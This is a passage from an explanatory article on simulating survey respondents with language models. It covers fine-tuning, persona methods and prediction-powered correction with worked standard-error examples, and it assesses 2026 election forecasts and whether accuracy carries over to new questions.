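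Richer data help most when researchers already know people's views on related subjects and want to ask follow-up questions. The evidence doesn't support using twins to predict what those people will do with their money or how they will react to something unlike anything in their profiles.

### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also change the model itself. Suh and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on survey data to predict how public opinion divides. Bang and colleagues say this approach makes simulations more faithful to people but requires records from real respondents.

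Park and colleagues show how much those records can help. An open model with 27 billion parameters correctly predicted 69.0% of survey answers from people's interviews and other answers. After fine-tuning, it predicted 75.2%, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 without such training. However, the fine-tuning used other participants' answers to the same questions. This approach is useful for filling in missing answers when only some people have answered a question, but not for predicting answers to a question nobody has been asked.

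Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on earlier Baltimore surveys and had it predict answers to 22 new questions. Training made the model better at ranking the questions by how much people disagreed, raising the correlation from 0.31 to about 0.44, but the simulated residents still agreed with one another too much. The model became slightly worse at ranking the questions by average answer. Training on the 2024 survey raised the correlation for differences between conservatives and liberals from 0.08 to 0.54, but training on the 2025 survey raised it only to 0.11. The real differences were small and hard to rank reliably, so the 0.54 may be partly due to luck.

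Training can also have side effects. Taubenfeld and colleagues' fine-tuning changed the opinions of agents with no party, and Park's fine-tuned model gave the same answer for nearly everyone in the economic games.

Bang and colleagues tried to correct the relationships between simulated voters' opinions without training the model. They started from a long-standing finding in political science that most people form opinions issue by issue, which they trace to Philip Converse. For example, a Democrat may want both strict climate rules and low taxes. People who follow politics closely are more likely to hold the whole set of opinions associated with their party, and nearly all simulated voters behave like these committed partisans.

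The usual ways to make personas less uniform are to raise the temperature, add a life story or tell the model that real people hold mixed views. Bang and colleagues found that these mainly made the answers more random. With the Qwen model, such personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people when asked the same questions again. Random answers reduce the correlation between opinions, but they don't reproduce real people's mixed views, because a real Democrat who wants low taxes will usually still want them ten days later.

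Their *latent-predisposition personas* have lasting differences instead. The method has four steps:

1. The program randomly gives each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some departures from the party line. Personas with high interest have no departures, and those with low interest have many.
2. The model computes the probability of each answer for each persona.
3. The program makes the likelier answers likelier still, by raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. With the setting the researchers chose, a 60% chance against 40% becomes about 94% against 6%. The persona will then usually repeat its answer.
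4. The program adjusts the results to match real survey totals, either for everybody or for each party.

With Qwen, on the survey in the table above, these personas were 95% as consistent as people. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.10 times as correlated as in the human sample. The overall error in the pattern of correlations was 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. When Bang and colleagues made the other kinds of persona about as consistent as people, those personas' errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. The method helped less with GPT-6.1 Sol, partly because the third step needs answer probabilities that the researchers couldn't get from that model.

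The fourth step limits the method's uses. If the program requires data on how Democrats and Republicans answered each question, a pollster can't use the simulation to predict those answers. It could help someone who has only published totals and wants to study how opinions combine, such as how many Republicans probably favour both lower taxes and more spending on veterans. The personas also don't represent particular people, because their departures from the party line are random.

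### Correcting the answers with human data

A researcher can leave the model as it is, measure its error on a sample of real people and subtract that error. Statisticians call one version of this *prediction-powered inference*. The researcher interviews n people, creates a twin of each, and simulates N other people in the same way. The estimate is the simulated average plus the average gap between people and their twins:

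$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{f}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $\tilde{f}_i$ is the answer of a simulated person nobody interviewed, $y_j$ is a real person's answer and $f_j$ is the answer of that person's twin.

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Among 400 real people, 51% support it, but 60% of their simulated twins do. The twins overstate support by 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

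Whether this improves on the 400 interviews depends on how often people and their twins disagree. Let d be the share of pairs that disagree, g the average gap (here −0.09) and p the simulated level of support (0.62). The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

If 25% of the pairs disagree, the standard error is about 2.5 points, the same as from the 400 interviews alone, so the simulation adds no precision. If only 10% disagree, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, which would take roughly 990 interviews without the simulation. Simulating more people would hardly help in either case, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 pairs.

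The researcher can do better by giving the simulation less weight. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) applies this idea to experiments, where even biased simulated answers may improve an estimate from a small human sample if they contain some information about the real effect. In the polling example, the estimate becomes 51 + w(62 − 60), where w is the weight. A weight of 1 gives the 53% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. With the best weight, the interviews are worth

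$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{r^2}{1 + n/N}}$$

where r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. At 25% disagreement, r is about 0.5, the best weight is also about 0.5, and the 400 interviews become worth about 530. But at r = 0.20, the average in Peng's study, they would be worth only about 416. A correlation that weak would save the pollster 16 interviews.

A test of the method on behavioural experiments had similarly modest results. According to *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), corrected answers from fine-tuned models made estimates slightly more precise, but no more than a conventional statistical model of the same data did. The simulations also couldn't supply the size of a treatment's effect, which such experiments are run to measure. Their predicted effects depended on the differences between conditions in the pilot data, so the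 models seem to have copied those differences.

*Validating language models as study participants* explains that better prompts and fine-tuning may be good enough for exploration but lack the statistical guarantees that researchers need to confirm a hypothesis. Correction with human data provides these guarantees if its assumptions hold. The interviewed people must be a random sample of the population that the simulation represents, or the researcher must weight them to resemble one. Their simulated twins must be made in the same way as the other simulated people, from equally detailed profiles that leave out the answers being tested. If many of the interviewed people are bogus respondents, the correction will move the estimate toward their false answers.

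Each subgroup also needs its own human data. Suppose the simulation overstates support by 9 points overall but understates it by 5 among Black Republicans. Subtracting 9 points from their result would increase the error to 14. The researcher needs to measure the gap among Black Republicans themselves, but the 400 interviews might include only a handful of them. Even with 40, the standard error would be almost 5 points if simulated and human answers disagreed 10% of the time, and nearly 8 if they disagreed 25% of the time. Correction therefore makes most sense for a pollster who is already interviewing people and wants a somewhat more precise overall estimate, but it can't make up for a group the pollster failed to reach.

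### Predictions made before the result

Remedies are easiest to judge by predictions made before the outcome is known, such as forecasts of the 2026 midterms. Elections should suit simulation because models' training data contains so much about how different kinds of people vote.

Jonaitis and colleagues used richer personas in an academic forecast of the House elections. They gave each one a biography and memories of important events, showed some of them news, and led them through the stages that people are thought to go through when answering a survey. Compared with personas that had only demographic details, this moved the estimates toward the Democrats, in the direction of contemporary polls but well past them. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The benchmark was polls from a single week, not the election result, so part of the gap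 could be polling error.

Five weeks before the Senate elections, Verasight used GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states and forecast the races. The sample already reflected the 2024 results and a 2026 survey of party identification. The forecasts were right about the winner in nine races, and polling averages from the same date were right in ten. Verasight sells human surveys, so it has an interest in simulations doing badly.

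The simulation overstated the Republican margin by an average of 5.7 points, and the polls overstated it by 3.8. Removing these biases would have reduced the typical error from 8.3 points to about 6.0 for the simulation and from 6.4 to about 5.1 for the polls. Much of the simulation's disadvantage was therefore a uniform error that a correction might remove. But a forecaster would have had to know the size of the bias before the election. A correction based on another simulation could have increased the error, since Jonaitis and colleagues' personas leaned toward the Democrats.

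Differences between groups of simulated voters were usually in the right direction but too small. The simulations were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose choices are harder to infer from party or past votes.

Bafna and colleagues' registered predictions are better evidence about ordinary survey questions, and the researchers had no business interest in polling. For 14 of the 22 new questions, the simulated average was within 0.10 of the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also ranked the questions by how much city and county residents differed almost as well as a random half of the real sample did. These results support using simulations to choose between draft questions, but not publishing the simulated answers, because some of the remaining errors were very large.

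### Whether accuracy transfers to new questions

A remedy is most valuable if it still works on questions nobody has asked before, and accuracy on familiar questions is a poor guide to whether it will. In a separate test in June, Verasight gave GPT-5.4 agents detailed profiles and asked them 16 questions. The results were off by about two points on approval of Trump and on voting for Congress, but by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Party, ideology and past vote explain more than 95% of the variation in presidential approval, so a model given all three has little left to predict.

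Peng and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option has been selected for them in advance. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic, published experiment but none in a new one. The model may have been repeating the published result rather than predicting how people behave. Testing only the classic experiment would have made the twins look realistic.

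To test convincingly whether a remedy transfers to new subjects, researchers would settle every detail of it before registering predictions for a random selection of new questions, including some on subjects absent from the training data. They would then compare the errors on new and familiar subjects. If fine-tuning cut the average error from 12 points to 6 on familiar subjects but only from 12 to 11 on new ones, the model would have learned about the familiar subjects rather than about people in general.

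The predictions should also have to be more accurate than cheap alternatives, such as a statistical model based on last year's survey or interviews with 50 people. Researchers would need to report the average error, the errors for each group and the largest errors, since a campaign usually acts on the answer to one question about one group. For experiments, they could pair each well-known study with a new one that tests the same behaviour in an unfamiliar way.

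A correction that works on one model would need to be tested again on the next. Ratto found that models distort groups differently, so the same correction may increase another model's error.
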